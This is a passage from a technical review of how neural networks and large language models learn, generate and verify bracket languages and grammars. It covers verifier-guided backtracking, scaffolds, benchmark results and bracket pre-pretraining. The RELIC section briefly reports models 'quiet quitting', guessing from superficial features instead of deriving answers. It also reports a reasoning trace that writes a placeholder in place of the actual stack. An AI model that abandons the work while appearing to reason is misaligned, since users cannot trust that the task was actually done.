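Of 225 remaining mistakes analyzed, 222 were closing brackets of the wrong type and three were strings that ended too early. The program had used up all its corrections in every case. The model often assigned high probability to its mistakes, and in one example it gave the wrong bracket a probability of 0.998. Tokenwise rejection would need more than 600 draws on average to get past such a token, while constrained decoding with a stack would exclude it immediately. Brackets therefore don't require a learned verifier, but the experiment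 is useful as a test of such verifiers.

### The same method on code

The experimenters then had CodeLlama, a model with 7 billion parameters, write test cases for a short Python function that appends an item to a list. They requested 800 test cases in each run and scored the run by the share that were both correct and different from one another.

| Method | Score (%) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
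| Best sampling settings, no verifier | 66.0 | 4.2 |
| Backtracking at random | 66.3 | 2.7 |
| Backtracking with learned verifier | 71.4 | 1.1 |
| Backtracking with exact checker | 71.9 | 2.2 |

The improvement from 66.0 to 71.4 percent is only slightly larger than the uncertainty in the baseline. The evidence was stronger when the function had a misleading name, such as "add" or "exp", because the baseline fell to 60.6 percent while the learned verifier still reached 71.0 percent.

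Replacing the learned verifier with an exact one hardly helped, so the verifier was not the main limitation. A checker can reject a wrong test case, but it cannot make the model write eight good ones. In one sample, CodeLlama wrote seven test cases and then moved on to unrelated functions. Allowing more backtracking, by raising the limit from four corrections to ten, lowered the learned verifier's score to 69.2 percent.

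Another common method generates several candidates for each line and keeps the one that the verifier scores highest. It scored 68.4 percent with two candidates but 55.9 percent with eight, even though using eight took about three times as many model calls.

### How errors in the verifier add up

A learned verifier misses some mistakes, so it only delays the decline in the share of valid strings as length grows. Suppose a model makes a fatal mistake on 0.1 percent of its tokens and the verifier catches 90 percent of those mistakes. The share of valid 500-token strings then rises from 61 to 95 percent, but at 5,000 tokens the share with the verifier is also 61 percent.

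A less obvious problem is that a verifier's errors in estimating future validity can skew the program's choices among valid letters. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with strings of a's, b's and c's. The model picks letters at random, and a string is valid if it contains no c, so on average half of the letters in a valid string should be a's. If the verifier overestimates future validity by 10 percent whenever the last letter is an a, the program chooses a with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 52.4 percent.

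This adds about two a's to a string of 100 letters, well within the normal variation of five, but about 238 to a string of 10,000 letters, where the normal variation is 50. Every string is still valid, but almost every long string has visibly too many a's. The distance from the correct distribution grows with the square root of the length until it nears its maximum.

Another example is a verifier that always detects errors one token late. If it accepts `([)` and detects the wrong bracket only after the next token, tokenwise rejection gets stuck, because the verifier rejects every possible continuation. The program then needs a way to backtrack and remove the wrong bracket.

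### A random walk that can go back

Rohatgi and colleagues respond with an algorithm called VGB, which treats generation as a random walk among partial strings. Let g(s) be the verifier's estimate of the future validity f(s). From a partial string s, each round works as follows:

1. With probability 1/2, do nothing. This prevents the walk from alternating forever between odd and even lengths.
2. Otherwise, give the option of erasing the last token the weight g(s).
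3. Give the option of adding token a the weight q(a | s) · g(sa).
4. Choose one of these options with probability proportional to its weight.

For a complete string, the membership test replaces the estimate, so g is 1 for a valid string and 0 for an invalid one. In the example with the late verifier, every continuation of `([)` has weight 0, so the walk has to go back to `([`, where it can choose the correct bracket.

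The exact final check also corrects the probabilities. Multiplying all the weights at s by q(s), the model's probability of writing s, doesn't change the probability of each move from s. The weight for adding a token then equals the weight for erasing it from the longer string. In the long run, a random walk with symmetric weights visits each point in proportion to the total weight of its connections. A complete string x has only one connection, with weight q(x) · g(x), so the walk visits valid strings in proportion to q(x) and never visits invalid ones. Errors in the intermediate estimates affect how long the walk takes to approach this distribution, but not the distribution itself.

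Letting the walk go back slows generation. When the estimates are exact, the weight for going back equals the total weight for going forward, so the walk is equally likely to go back or forward and takes roughly n² steps to cover n tokens. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that if every estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth, the number of steps needed grows like n² · (1 + ε)⁴, apart from logarithmic factors. Because the walk may stop at an incomplete string, the basic version needs about n³ steps, though a modification reduces this to n². Rejection sampling, by comparison, can need exponentially many steps.

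If the estimates are accurate only on average and no exact final check is available, the algorithm is guaranteed only to give most valid strings a probability not too far below the correct one, and it may not reproduce the distribution.

Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on 32-symbol Dyck strings. The model had trained mostly on square brackets, but the prompt consisted of 16 round ones. They compared VGB with methods that generate up to 32 candidate blocks and use the verifier to choose among them. No setting of these methods clearly beat VGB on both accuracy and the number of distinct correct answers.

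For Python test cases, VGB matched the correct distribution of lengths more closely than tokenwise sampling did, with errors of 69.8 and 92.2 respectively. The two methods were about equal on the types of object in the tests and on the share of distinct answers. In these experiments the walk stopped at its first complete string to save time, so the long-run guarantee does not strictly apply.

### Repairing any position

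Left-to-right backtracking is inefficient when the error is near the beginning. If the second of 32 brackets is wrong, the program must erase 31 symbols to reach it. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (Jeon, Vuong and Tao, 2026) adapts the random walk to models that can fill in positions in any order. This version can mask any single symbol and have the model fill it in again. It favours erasing symbols whose removal increases the estimated chance that the finished string will be valid.

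The test was to repair complete but invalid Dyck-2 strings. The table shows the percentage that each method made valid. The versions with momentum tend to keep erasing or keep filling, so they waste fewer steps switching between the two.

| Method | Basic (%) | With momentum (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Erase only from the end | 25.64 | 80.92 |
| Mask any position | 99.41 | 97.54 |

In the basic version, the method of masking any position took about 30 moves per string. It suits this task because the errors are already in a finished string. A checker that ran from the first symbol would have prevented most of them.

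Jeon and colleagues also generated Sudoku grids with a crude verifier that checked only whether a partial grid already broke a rule. A partial grid can follow every rule and still be impossible to complete. The unguided model produced valid grids 92.9 percent of the time. Adding the verifier without a way to undo earlier steps lowered this to 86.9 percent, while the walk with momentum reached 100 percent. Picking the best of 16 unguided attempts reached 99.3 percent, so simple rejection was almost as good for a model whose grids were already mostly valid.

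### Can a model learn to backtrack on its own?

A program that calls a model repeatedly and keeps track of the results is often called a scaffold. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) asked whether training can give a model the benefits of a scaffold. They recorded everything a model and its scaffold wrote, including the corrections, trained a student network on these traces, and then ran the student without the scaffold.

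The Dyck strings were 64 symbols long and used four bracket types, with frequencies of 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent. A harder test reversed these frequencies. In the simplest scaffold, an exact checker flagged each wrong token. The program then deleted the last four tokens and let the model write them again, up to 50 times. The student models were the same size as the original model, about 680,000 parameters, and could delete their last four tokens by writing a special token.

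| Network | Usual frequencies (%) | Reversed frequencies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.7 | 65.0 |
| Original model with scaffold | 99.6 | 87.3 |
| Student, traces with usual frequencies | 96.6 | 54.3 |
| Student, traces with one quarter reversed | 97.0 | 67.7 |

Gai and colleagues describe the student as recovering the scaffold's accuracy at the usual frequencies, but its error rate is 3.0 percent, more than seven times the scaffold's 0.4 percent. At the reversed frequencies, the better student barely improved on the original model. The scaffold failed on 12.7 percent of these strings, even though its checker was perfect. The scaffold only makes the model try again, and a model that gives the wrong bracket a high probability can repeat the mistake. Constrained decoding would have excluded that bracket.

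Students trained on traces from VGB did worse relative to their teacher. Varying the number of traces from 1,000 to 20,000, training for longer, or mixing in ordinary examples did not close the gap. Making the student larger narrowed it, which suggests that limited capacity was part of the problem.

Gai and colleagues support this explanation with a theorem about finding a path through a directed graph. A scaffold can search the graph step by step, even if the model can only check whether an edge connects two points. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and only about log n steps of written reasoning cannot solve the whole problem for every graph. The theorem does not directly explain the results on brackets, because recognizing Dyck strings is an easier problem that lies in TC⁰.

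The study's arithmetic task used nested expressions modulo 11 with 20 operators. The model simplified each expression one operation at a time, and the scaffold drew 16 candidates for each step. An exact checker compared the candidates with the correct step, and the scaffold backtracked if all 16 were wrong. Writing out the steps lets the checker reject an error before the final digit, which it can't do for a plain digit sum, but the checker has to do all the arithmetic itself.

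Gai and colleagues trained three-layer transformers to write between 0 and 20 of the intermediate steps before giving the answer. With the checker, all of them had high accuracy. Without it, the transformers that wrote few steps did far worse. Accuracy without the checker rose sharply between 18 and 19 steps, and transformers that wrote at least 19 steps did as well without the checker as with it.

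## How well do prompted large language models follow such grammars?

The networks in the previous sections mostly learned one language each, from thousands of examples. A pretrained large language model can instead read a rule in its prompt and try to apply it straight away. Models from 2025 often applied the rules correctly for short strings and small grammars, but their accuracy fell steeply as the strings grew longer, the nesting deeper or the grammar larger.

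### What changes when the rule is in the prompt

Pretraining data includes large amounts of program code, which contains many balanced brackets. A model's correct answer may therefore come from its training rather than from the rule in the prompt. To rule this out, researchers generate new grammars at random or replace familiar keywords with meaningless strings.

Large models also receive brackets in a different form. In most small-network experiments each bracket was one token, but a large model's tokenizer merges common character sequences and may turn `()` or `))` into a single token. The model can then miscount the brackets even if it has learned the rule.

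Most importantly, a large model can reason in text before it answers. Each written step adds computation that a single pass through the network cannot provide, but it also uses output tokens, which providers limit.

General benchmarks for language models began to include bracket tasks in 2022. BIG-bench, a large collaborative benchmark, gives the model the beginning of a string with four bracket types and asks for the missing closing brackets. HELM, an evaluation suite from Stanford University, has a similar task with three types. Each prompt has exactly one correct answer if the model is not allowed to open new brackets. In 2025, BIG-bench's successor, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, replaced the BIG-bench task with a harder one, in which the model must find the first mistake in a written solution to a bracket problem.

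### Long bracket strings

*Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* compares small trained networks with three leading models of November 2025: Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Thinking. Its version of Dyck-(30,5) uses four punctuation pairs and 26 letter pairs, where `M` opens a bracket and `m` closes it. After every symbol, the model must write the closing bracket that matches the top of the stack, or an asterisk if the stack is empty. For the string `MNnSs`, the correct answer is `mnmsm`. The prompt gives the stack algorithm in pseudocode and forbids code tools.

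The test strings open a few brackets and then keep opening and closing one more. The depth hardly changes, but the model has to keep track of the outer brackets for the whole string. The three leading models' accuracy fell rapidly as the strings got longer. The researchers could test them reliably only up to about 1,000 symbols, because the reasoning and the answer together had to fit into 32,000 tokens for Claude and 64,000 for the other two. At 1,000 symbols, Claude's limit leaves only 32 tokens per symbol.

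A recurrent network with 1.4 million parameters, trained on strings of at most 40 symbols, still got about 80 percent of its predictions right on strings of 100,000 symbols. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model, on the same short strings. It stayed accurate on longer strings than the three leading models did, but its accuracy fell to about 50 percent at 20,480 symbols.

Half of the positions in these strings are easy, because the answer is the partner of the bracket just opened. A model that retains no information about the outer bracket therefore still scores about 50 percent. If the small network got all the easy positions right, its score of 80 percent means it got about 60 percent of the hard ones right. Its output for a string of 100,000 symbols would contain about 20,000 errors.

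The small network had trained for exactly this task, so the comparison provides little evidence about which model is better in general. But the large models were given the complete algorithm and only had to carry it out. In one sample of Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning, the model copies out part of the string and then writes "Stack: [previous stack state]", a placeholder where the actual brackets should be. However, the visible text may be a summary of the model's full reasoning.

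In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026), Laber, Shafi and colleagues tested whether larger models do better, using five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. These are smaller models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and they are much weaker than the best models of 2026.

The models had to recognize Dyck-3 strings and determine the parity of bit strings. The strings had up to 500 symbols, with 100 strings for each length, and each model could write up to 75,000 tokens. The researchers described accuracy at length n by a curve:

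accuracy(n) = a + (b − a) · exp(−n/ν)

Here b is the accuracy for very short strings, a is the level accuracy approaches for long ones, and ν measures how quickly accuracy approaches a as strings get longer. The table gives ν at the recommended temperature of 0.6, using the version of the curve that predicted held-out results better for both tasks.

| Parameters (billions) | ν for brackets | ν for parity |
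|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 27 | 25 |
| 7 | 42 | 81 |
| 14 | 39 | 57 |
| 32 | 45 | 42 |
| 70 | 34 | 103 |

Laber and colleagues conclude that larger models can solve larger problems, with diminishing returns. For brackets at this temperature, the evidence is also compatible with no growth in ν. The larger models differed from the smaller ones mainly on long strings, where their accuracy levelled off near 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing. The smaller models' accuracy fell towards zero because they often failed to give an answer.

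A ν of 34 corresponds to about a 3 percent chance per bracket that the model loses track and has to guess. At 100 brackets, the largest model's accuracy on this curve is within a few percentage points of guessing.

A model could answer the bracket test correctly without checking the nesting, because every invalid string was made by deleting one bracket and therefore has an odd length. However, almost all answers from the larger models contain the word "stack", which suggests that these models at least tried to use the proper method.

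### Recognizing strings from a new grammar

*RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 200 randomly generated context-free grammars, each with up to 500 rules that expand one placeholder into two others. Each prompt contained a whole grammar and a string of at most 50 symbols, and the model had to determine whether the grammar could produce the string. The paper appeared in July 2026, but its tests of OpenAI's models date from April and May 2025.

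| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| o3 | 70.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63.4 |
| o4-mini | 59.2 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 54.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.9 |
| Three small open models | 47.9–48.8 |

These scores give valid and invalid strings equal weight, so guessing scores 50 percent. All the models scored close to that on the largest grammars. Accuracy also dropped sharply once strings were longer than about 5 to 15 symbols. GPT-4.1 nano and mini labeled nearly all of the longest strings valid, while GPT-4.1 labeled most strings invalid at every length.

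The invalid strings were random sequences of the grammar's symbols. Nearly valid strings would probably have been harder, as they were for Butoi and colleagues' small classifiers.

As the strings grew longer, the length of the models' reasoning peaked early, at about 10 percent of the allowed tokens, and then fell. It should have kept increasing, because a standard parsing program needs time proportional to G · n³ for a grammar with G rules and a string of n symbols. Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the visible reasoning of the GPT-4.1 models. On short strings the models often tried to derive the string from the rules, but on longer ones they increasingly guessed from superficial features. One model rejected a string because it lacked a symbol that did not appear in the grammar.

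Petty and colleagues call this "quiet quitting". They could infer it for o3 and o4-mini only from the number of tokens, because OpenAI hides these models' reasoning. They also argue that the models could have succeeded with better strategies, which is doubtful for the hardest cases. The theory they cite implies that the number of reasoning steps must grow at least in proportion to G · n^1.7. For a grammar with 500 rules and a string of 50 symbols, this is about 390,000, while o3 can write at most 100,000 tokens. The comparison is rough because the formula omits constant factors. But for strings of 10 symbols the formula gives only about 25,000, so a token limit is a poor explanation for a decline that starts with such short strings.

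### Simulating machines and inferring rules

Some benchmarks require more than a yes-or-no answer. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents 115 tasks that range from finite automata to Turing machines, the standard model of general computation. In one task, the language model simulates a machine that recognizes palindromes. The language model must report the number of steps, the final state and how many marks of two kinds the machine has made. An answer counts as correct only if every part is right, so these scores are not validity rates.

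The April 2026 paper covers 12 models from 2024 and 2025. The best model, o3, solved 27.8 percent of the tasks completely and got 56.3 percent of the individual parts right. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of four models solved completely. The second column includes languages such as Dyck-k, where a stack machine never has more than one possible next step.

| Model | Regular | Context-free, no guessing | Context-free, with guessing | Context-sensitive | General computation |
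|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 33.3 | 20.7 | 28.6 | 25.0 | 21.7 |
| GPT-5 | 25.0 | 6.9 | 19.0 | 21.4 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3 | 20.7 | 23.8 | 7.1 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.8 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 9.1 | 9.5 |

Dong and colleagues' results don't support their claim that performance strictly follows the order of the language classes. GPT-5 did worst on the second class and DeepSeek V3.1 on the first. Each class has only 15 to 29 tasks, and GPT-5's 6.9 percent is two tasks out of 29, so small differences between classes mean little.

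The researchers also drew 32 answers per task from DeepSeek V3.1. At least one was correct for 39.1 percent of the tasks, compared with 12.5 percent for a single answer. The most common answer was correct for 17.4 percent. Based on the gain from each doubling of the number of answers, they estimate that exceeding 90 percent would take more than 10,000 answers per task, plus a perfect checker to find the correct one. They call such a checker unrealistic, although their benchmark has one for every task. Ordinary programs solve each task in less than a millisecond, while the models took from about ten seconds to several minutes.

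In a 2025 study, the models usually had to work out the rule from examples. Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025), in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, drew random automata with three states and an alphabet of a, b and c. One such automaton adds the symbols modulo 3, with a, b and c standing for 0, 1 and 2. The study has two tasks:

- **Completing.** The model sees 30 valid strings of ten symbols and the first five symbols of a new one. It must add one to five symbols so that the result is valid.
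- **Classifying.** The model sees a string of 30 symbols. After each of the first 29, a 1 or a 0 shows whether the string up to that point is valid, and the model must supply the last label.

Gupta and colleagues report that the language models they tested, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini and GPT-5, did worse than n-gram programs, which look for earlier places where the last few symbols were the same and copy what came next. The models did worse whether they answered directly or reasoned first.

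The sum modulo 3 is one of the hardest cases for completion. In many automata, some symbol or short sequence always leads to the same state, so a model can ignore everything before it. In a running sum, every b and c shifts the remainder and nothing resets it, so matching the last few symbols doesn't help. If only one remainder is valid, a random completion succeeds one time in three. A wrong completion doesn't show whether the model inferred the wrong rule or misapplied the right one.

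### Writing programs in a new language

Li, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs*, gave models the grammar of an unfamiliar programming language and asked them to write programs in it. The programs control a robot that moves on a grid and picks up objects. They can contain loops, conditions and arithmetic nested inside one another. To remove familiar cues, the researchers replaced keywords with random strings, so "loop" might become `v_takv`.

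Each of the three tasks had 200 prompts. The model judged whether a given program was valid, wrote any program that would bring the robot to a given final state, or translated detailed instructions into a program with the same nesting. Li and colleagues scored the written programs on three levels. A program is valid if a parser accepts it under the grammar. It has the right behaviour if it leaves the robot in the correct final state. It has the right meaning if its structure is identical to the reference program's.

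The table gives the April 2026 paper's results, in percent, for programs nested up to ten levels deep. All models reasoned in text first.

| Model | Judging | Reach a goal: valid | Reach a goal: right behaviour | Translate: valid | Translate: right behaviour | Translate: right meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.0 | 100 | 96.5 | 68.5 | 60.0 | 39.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 83.5 | 100 | 90.0 | 65.0 | 60.5 | 6.0 |
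| Qwen3-235B | 92.0 | 96.0 | 76.5 | 40.0 | 34.5 | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.0 | 95.5 | 60.0 | 38.0 | 16.0 | 10.0 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 41.0 | 91.5 | 85.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

How reliably a model writes valid programs can depend on whether it chooses the program itself. Given only a goal, it can write a short, flat program, while the instructions force it to nest blocks deeply. This is the gap between free generation and completion described earlier. It explains why all of DeepSeek-V3.2's programs were valid when it was given a goal, but only 68.5 percent were when it followed instructions. The results for MiniMax M2.1 also show that testing recognition is a poor substitute for testing generation. It judged whether programs were valid less accurately than chance, yet 91.5 percent of the programs it wrote for a goal were valid.

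The two stricter scores, behaviour and meaning, need careful interpretation. Models often evaluated an expression instead of copying its structure. A model that turns "(4 times 4) times (4 plus 3)" into 112 has the right value, but its program no longer matches the reference. This counts as an error because the prompt asked for the exact structure, but it is a different kind of error from losing track of the nesting. Such errors may explain why GPT-5-mini scored 60.5 percent on behaviour and only 6.0 percent on meaning. The behaviour score can also miss real mistakes. If a loop runs zero times or a condition is false, the robot ends up in the right place whatever the block contains.

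### Length, depth, symbols or effort?

Li and colleagues varied the translation task for one model, Mimo-V2-flash. The standard setting has ten levels of nesting, meaningless keywords and an alternative ("else") branch in half of the conditions.

| Setting | Valid (%) | Right meaning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.5 | 9.0 |
| 2 levels of nesting | 42.0 | 39.0 |
| 20 levels of nesting | 10.0 | 0.5 |
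| English keywords | 24.5 | 10.5 |
| Many parentheses, as in Lisp | 16.0 | 4.5 |

English keywords raised validity by only 3 points over unfamiliar ones. With 200 prompts per setting, the standard error of such a difference is about 4 points, so the effect could be chance. It is therefore weak evidence for the claim in the paper's abstract that models rely on the meaning of familiar keywords.

Depth had a much larger effect, but these programs also get longer as they get deeper, because the generator fills every block with new statements. Depth and length also rise together in Laber and colleagues' bracket strings. Their generator is biased toward opening brackets, so a string of 500 symbols typically reaches a depth of about 80. The Dyck-(30,5) study kept depth nearly constant, and accuracy still fell with length, so length alone is enough to cause failures. It is less clear how much depth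 adds in large models. Measuring that would take an experiment like the one Bhattamishra and colleagues ran on small networks.

Written reasoning clearly helps in some tests. With two levels of nesting, Mimo-V2-flash wrote valid programs 42.0 percent of the time when it reasoned first and 9.5 percent when it answered directly. Once Altabaa and colleagues allowed GPT-5 to reason, it solved parity at every length they tried. But Dong and colleagues found that turning on DeepSeek V3.1's reasoning mode raised its average on their tasks only from 12.5 to 13.9 percent. They also found that longer reasoning tended to go with lower scores, but this doesn't show that reasoning does harm, because hard tasks lead to both longer reasoning and more wrong answers.

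The most plausible explanation is that the models usually interpret the rules correctly but make mistakes in applying them. When Dong and colleagues had DeepSeek V3.1 grade wrong answers on a five-point scale, most models scored above 4 for understanding the terms and between 3.0 and 4.0 for applying the rules. A small chance of error at each step would produce the roughly exponential decline that Laber and colleagues measured. Petty and colleagues' results add a second cause, because a model that switches from deriving an answer to guessing does so before such errors could accumulate.

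### What if the model can run code?

A language model with a code tool does not need to track brackets itself, because it can write a stack checker in a few lines and run it. The Dyck-(30,5) prompt prohibited tools for this reason. Standard parsing programs could likewise answer every question in RELIC. For these tasks, scores without tools greatly underestimate what a current model with tools can do.

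The tool helps less when validity is only part of the task. Suppose every robot program were made valid, either by having the model retry until a parser accepted its output or by using grammar-constrained decoding. Of DeepSeek-V3.2's valid translations, 57.7 percent had the right meaning. If that share stayed the same, more than 40 percent of the programs would still be wrong. The share with the right meaning might be lower, because the prompts where the first attempt failed are probably harder.

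The program also needs the right input, and a model can make copying mistakes when it retypes a long string or a grammar with hundreds of rules. The surrounding software can avoid this by passing the original text directly to the checker.

Code can help even when the prompt doesn't include the rule. Gupta and colleagues' test has only 78,786 different three-state automata, so a program can try them all, keep those that fit the examples and choose the completion that most of them accept. The researchers used this method as an upper bound on performance. But whoever writes the program has to know that the rule comes from this small set, and the basic prompts did not include that information.

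## What carries over to code, data formats and natural language?

The finding that carries over most clearly is that small networks write well-formed equations with the wrong remainder. Similarly, recent language models write valid JSON almost every time but often fill it with wrong values. The results about nesting are less certain to carry over, although brackets are closely related to the grammar of programming languages and English.

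### From brackets to other grammars

By a theorem of Noam Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger, every context-free language L has the form

L = h(Dyck-n ∩ R)

for some number n of bracket types, some regular language R and some relabelling h. To build L, take all balanced strings with n types of bracket, keep those that also belong to R, and replace each bracket with symbols of L or with nothing.

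Two bracket types are enough to produce the binary palindromes of even length. Let R contain the strings in which every opening bracket comes before every closing one, and let h turn round brackets into 0 and square brackets into 1. The string `([])` then becomes 0110. R excludes the string `()[]`, which h would turn into 0011, and 0011 is not a palindrome.

Much of the syntax of programming languages and most of the syntax of English is context-free. Sennhauser and Berwick used the theorem to argue that a model of two bracket types should be powerful enough to handle any context-free language. But the theorem only describes how to build a set of strings, and the relabelling discards information that a reader needs. Each symbol in `([])` shows whether it opens or closes a pair, but the symbols in 0110 don't, so someone reading from left to right can't tell where the middle is. The stack procedure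 for brackets therefore doesn't recognize palindromes unless it can also guess where the middle is.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the rule, and Sennhauser and Berwick's LSTMs did not learn it. A network with 10 hidden units made 5.4 times as many errors on bracket distances left out of training as on those it had seen, and 5.9 times as many on left-out depths. In larger networks the ratio was between 8 and 14, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to explain the failure.

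### How deeply do people nest clauses?

In "The rat the cat chased escaped", nouns pair with verbs the way opening brackets pair with closing ones, so the last noun goes with the first verb. Most readers find it hard to follow a sentence with one more level of nesting, such as "The rat the cat the dog bit chased escaped".

People rarely write sentences with multiple nested clauses. In 2007 the linguist Fred Karlsson analyzed 119 real examples from seven European languages and found at most three clauses nested inside a main clause. In speech, multiple nesting was practically absent. With three nested clauses, four subjects can appear before any of their verbs. If each subject is either singular or plural, Dyck-(2,4) describes how the verbs must agree with them, and a finite automaton needs to distinguish only 31 possible stacks.

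This supports using depth-limited bracket languages as models of syntax. The review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) likewise describes them as a better match for natural language than the unbounded ones. Many linguists attribute the limit on depth to human memory rather than to grammar, but it matters for a language model either way, because the model learns from what people write.

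Balanced brackets still match natural language only loosely. English words often don't show their type. For example, "fish" can be singular or plural. Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer (2025), in *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models*, imitate this with a language called Dyck-u, which adds an unspecified bracket that can pair with any type. Some dependencies in natural language also cross. In Swiss German, several verbs can follow their objects in the same order, so the links between them cross like those between the brackets in `([)]`. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, note that only a few constructions in natural language require more than a context-free grammar.

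Arps and colleagues trained three architectures on both English and brackets. All three infer a tree for each input. One was best at long-distance bracket pairs and the most consistent overall, but none came first on every measure. A bracket score is therefore only a partial guide to choosing an architecture for English.

### Training on brackets before text

A more direct test of transfer is to train a network on an artificial language first and then on ordinary text. Researchers call the first stage pre-pretraining.

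In *Learning Music Helps You Read*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020) trained LSTMs on two bracket languages, one with nesting and one with paired symbols but no nesting. Both led to the same substantial gains on natural language. *Pretraining with Artificial Language* (2022) represented the two halves of a pair differently and reached a different conclusion about how much nesting matters. *Injecting structural hints* (2023) extended the comparison to four families of languages and found that those beyond context-free transferred best.

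Hu and colleagues briefly trained transformers on one of four languages before training them on text. The languages were Dyck-1, Dyck-64, Shuffle-Dyck with 64 bracket types, and a copying language with strings such as 123123. Shuffle-Dyck helped most, and the copying language did not help. At 1 billion parameters, a model trained only on text reached its final loss after 1.63 billion tokens. A model that started with Shuffle-Dyck reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33 percent fewer. Each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of text.

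In the control experiments, a first stage of training on random strings made the model worse, so extra training steps alone are not enough. A first stage on other text from the same source helped less than training on brackets. So did a first stage on strings from simple statistical models that matched how often single symbols, pairs or triples occurred in Shuffle-Dyck but did not enforce its rule. The researchers also identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for Shuffle-Dyck. After training on text, the model worked much better with only these heads than with a random half, so it was still using them.

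It is less clear which property of the brackets helps. Shuffle-Dyck accepts `([)]`, so strict nesting can't be essential. Hu and colleagues predicted that a good language would be both hierarchical and expressible in C-RASP, the counting language from the section on architectures. Shuffle-Dyck meets both conditions. Dyck-1 also meets them, but it did worse than Dyck-64, which C-RASP can't express.

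The 33 percent figure comes from a single run. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, tested English and five other European languages, with three random seeds per setting. For the smallest of their three model sizes, they tested 48 combinations of natural language, bracket language and tokenizer. Pre-pretraining helped in all three runs for 20 combinations, hurt in all three for 6, and had mixed effects for 22. English had the most consistent gains, with improvement in all three runs for seven of its eight combinations.

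Fifteen of the 20 consistent gains came with the Llama tokenizer and the other five with Gemma's. The experiment represented brackets as numbers, which Gemma's tokenizer splits into digits, so one bracket could become several tokens. Riazhskykh and colleagues expected languages with more crossing dependencies to benefit more from Shuffle-Dyck, but found no stable correlation.

In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens. At the three smaller sizes, training first on Shuffle-Dyck brackets raised the average over ten benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.4 points, while the same number of extra steps on ordinary text changed little. At 7 billion parameters, the average gain was 0.6 points. In one comparison at 3 billion parameters, a model that began with brackets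 scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while one without them scored 62.0 after 84 billion, a saving of at least 21 billion tokens.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then asked whether the brackets had taught the models grammar. They used BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical feature. The model should give the correct sentence in each pair a higher probability. They also measured how well a model could repeat a list of nouns from earlier in a text. The table shows how each type of first stage changed the results for models with 3 billion parameters, averaged over four mixtures of training text. For the noun lists, a negative change is an improvement.

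| First stage | Ten benchmarks (points) | BLiMP (points) | Loss on repeated noun lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle-Dyck | +1.3 | +0.5 | −0.063 |
| Brackets with markers for each pair | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.044 |
| Cellular automaton | +1.2 | +1.3 | −0.082 |
| Removing duplicates | −7.2 | −2.3 | +0.587 |

The cellular automaton, a grid of cells that a fixed rule updates step by step, has no grammar, yet it helped about as much as the brackets. Across model sizes and text mixtures, Shuffle-Dyck produced a stable gain on BLiMP in only one of 12 cases, compared with seven of 12 for the noun lists. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the useful skill is finding a particular earlier position, which is needed both to match a closing bracket to its partner and to copy from an earlier grid. They ran most configurations only once, which is a weakness given how much results varied with the seed in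 the six-language study.

Another experiment suggests that the order of retrieval can matter. Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, trained small models on sequences of push and pop operations that ended with the contents of the stack. After training on text, these models scored up to 3.9 points higher on questions that require several dependent steps, although they predicted text no better. The benefit disappeared when the researchers kept the same input sequences but replaced the stack with a queue, which removes the oldest item first. Stack training also brought no average improvement when it came after training on text.

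In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to code and mathematics. Their models reached the usual loss with 55 percent of the English text, 67 percent of the code or 86 percent of the mathematics problems. These savings came from tasks such as sorting and removing duplicates, not from brackets. Removing duplicates was among the most helpful tasks in this study but was harmful in Yamaguchi and colleagues' larger models.

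Training on balanced brackets (Dyck strings) improved retrieval in a two-layer transformer, raising its accuracy at recalling one of 30 stored values from 10 to 98 percent. For each skill, shuffling the symbols within the training sequences removed the benefit of the most helpful task.

### Valid JSON with wrong values

None of these gains is a validity rate, so they don't show whether a model makes fewer syntax errors. JSON is closer to the balanced-bracket test, because its objects and lists use two kinds of bracket that must nest. A checker also has to check the placement of commas and colons and ignore brackets inside quoted text, since `{"note": "]"}` is valid, but this takes only a few states in addition to the stack. Many applications also use a schema, which lists the permitted fields and their types. If the schema fixes every field and doesn't refer to itself, it limits the nesting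 depth, and the brackets follow a version of Dyck-(2,m).

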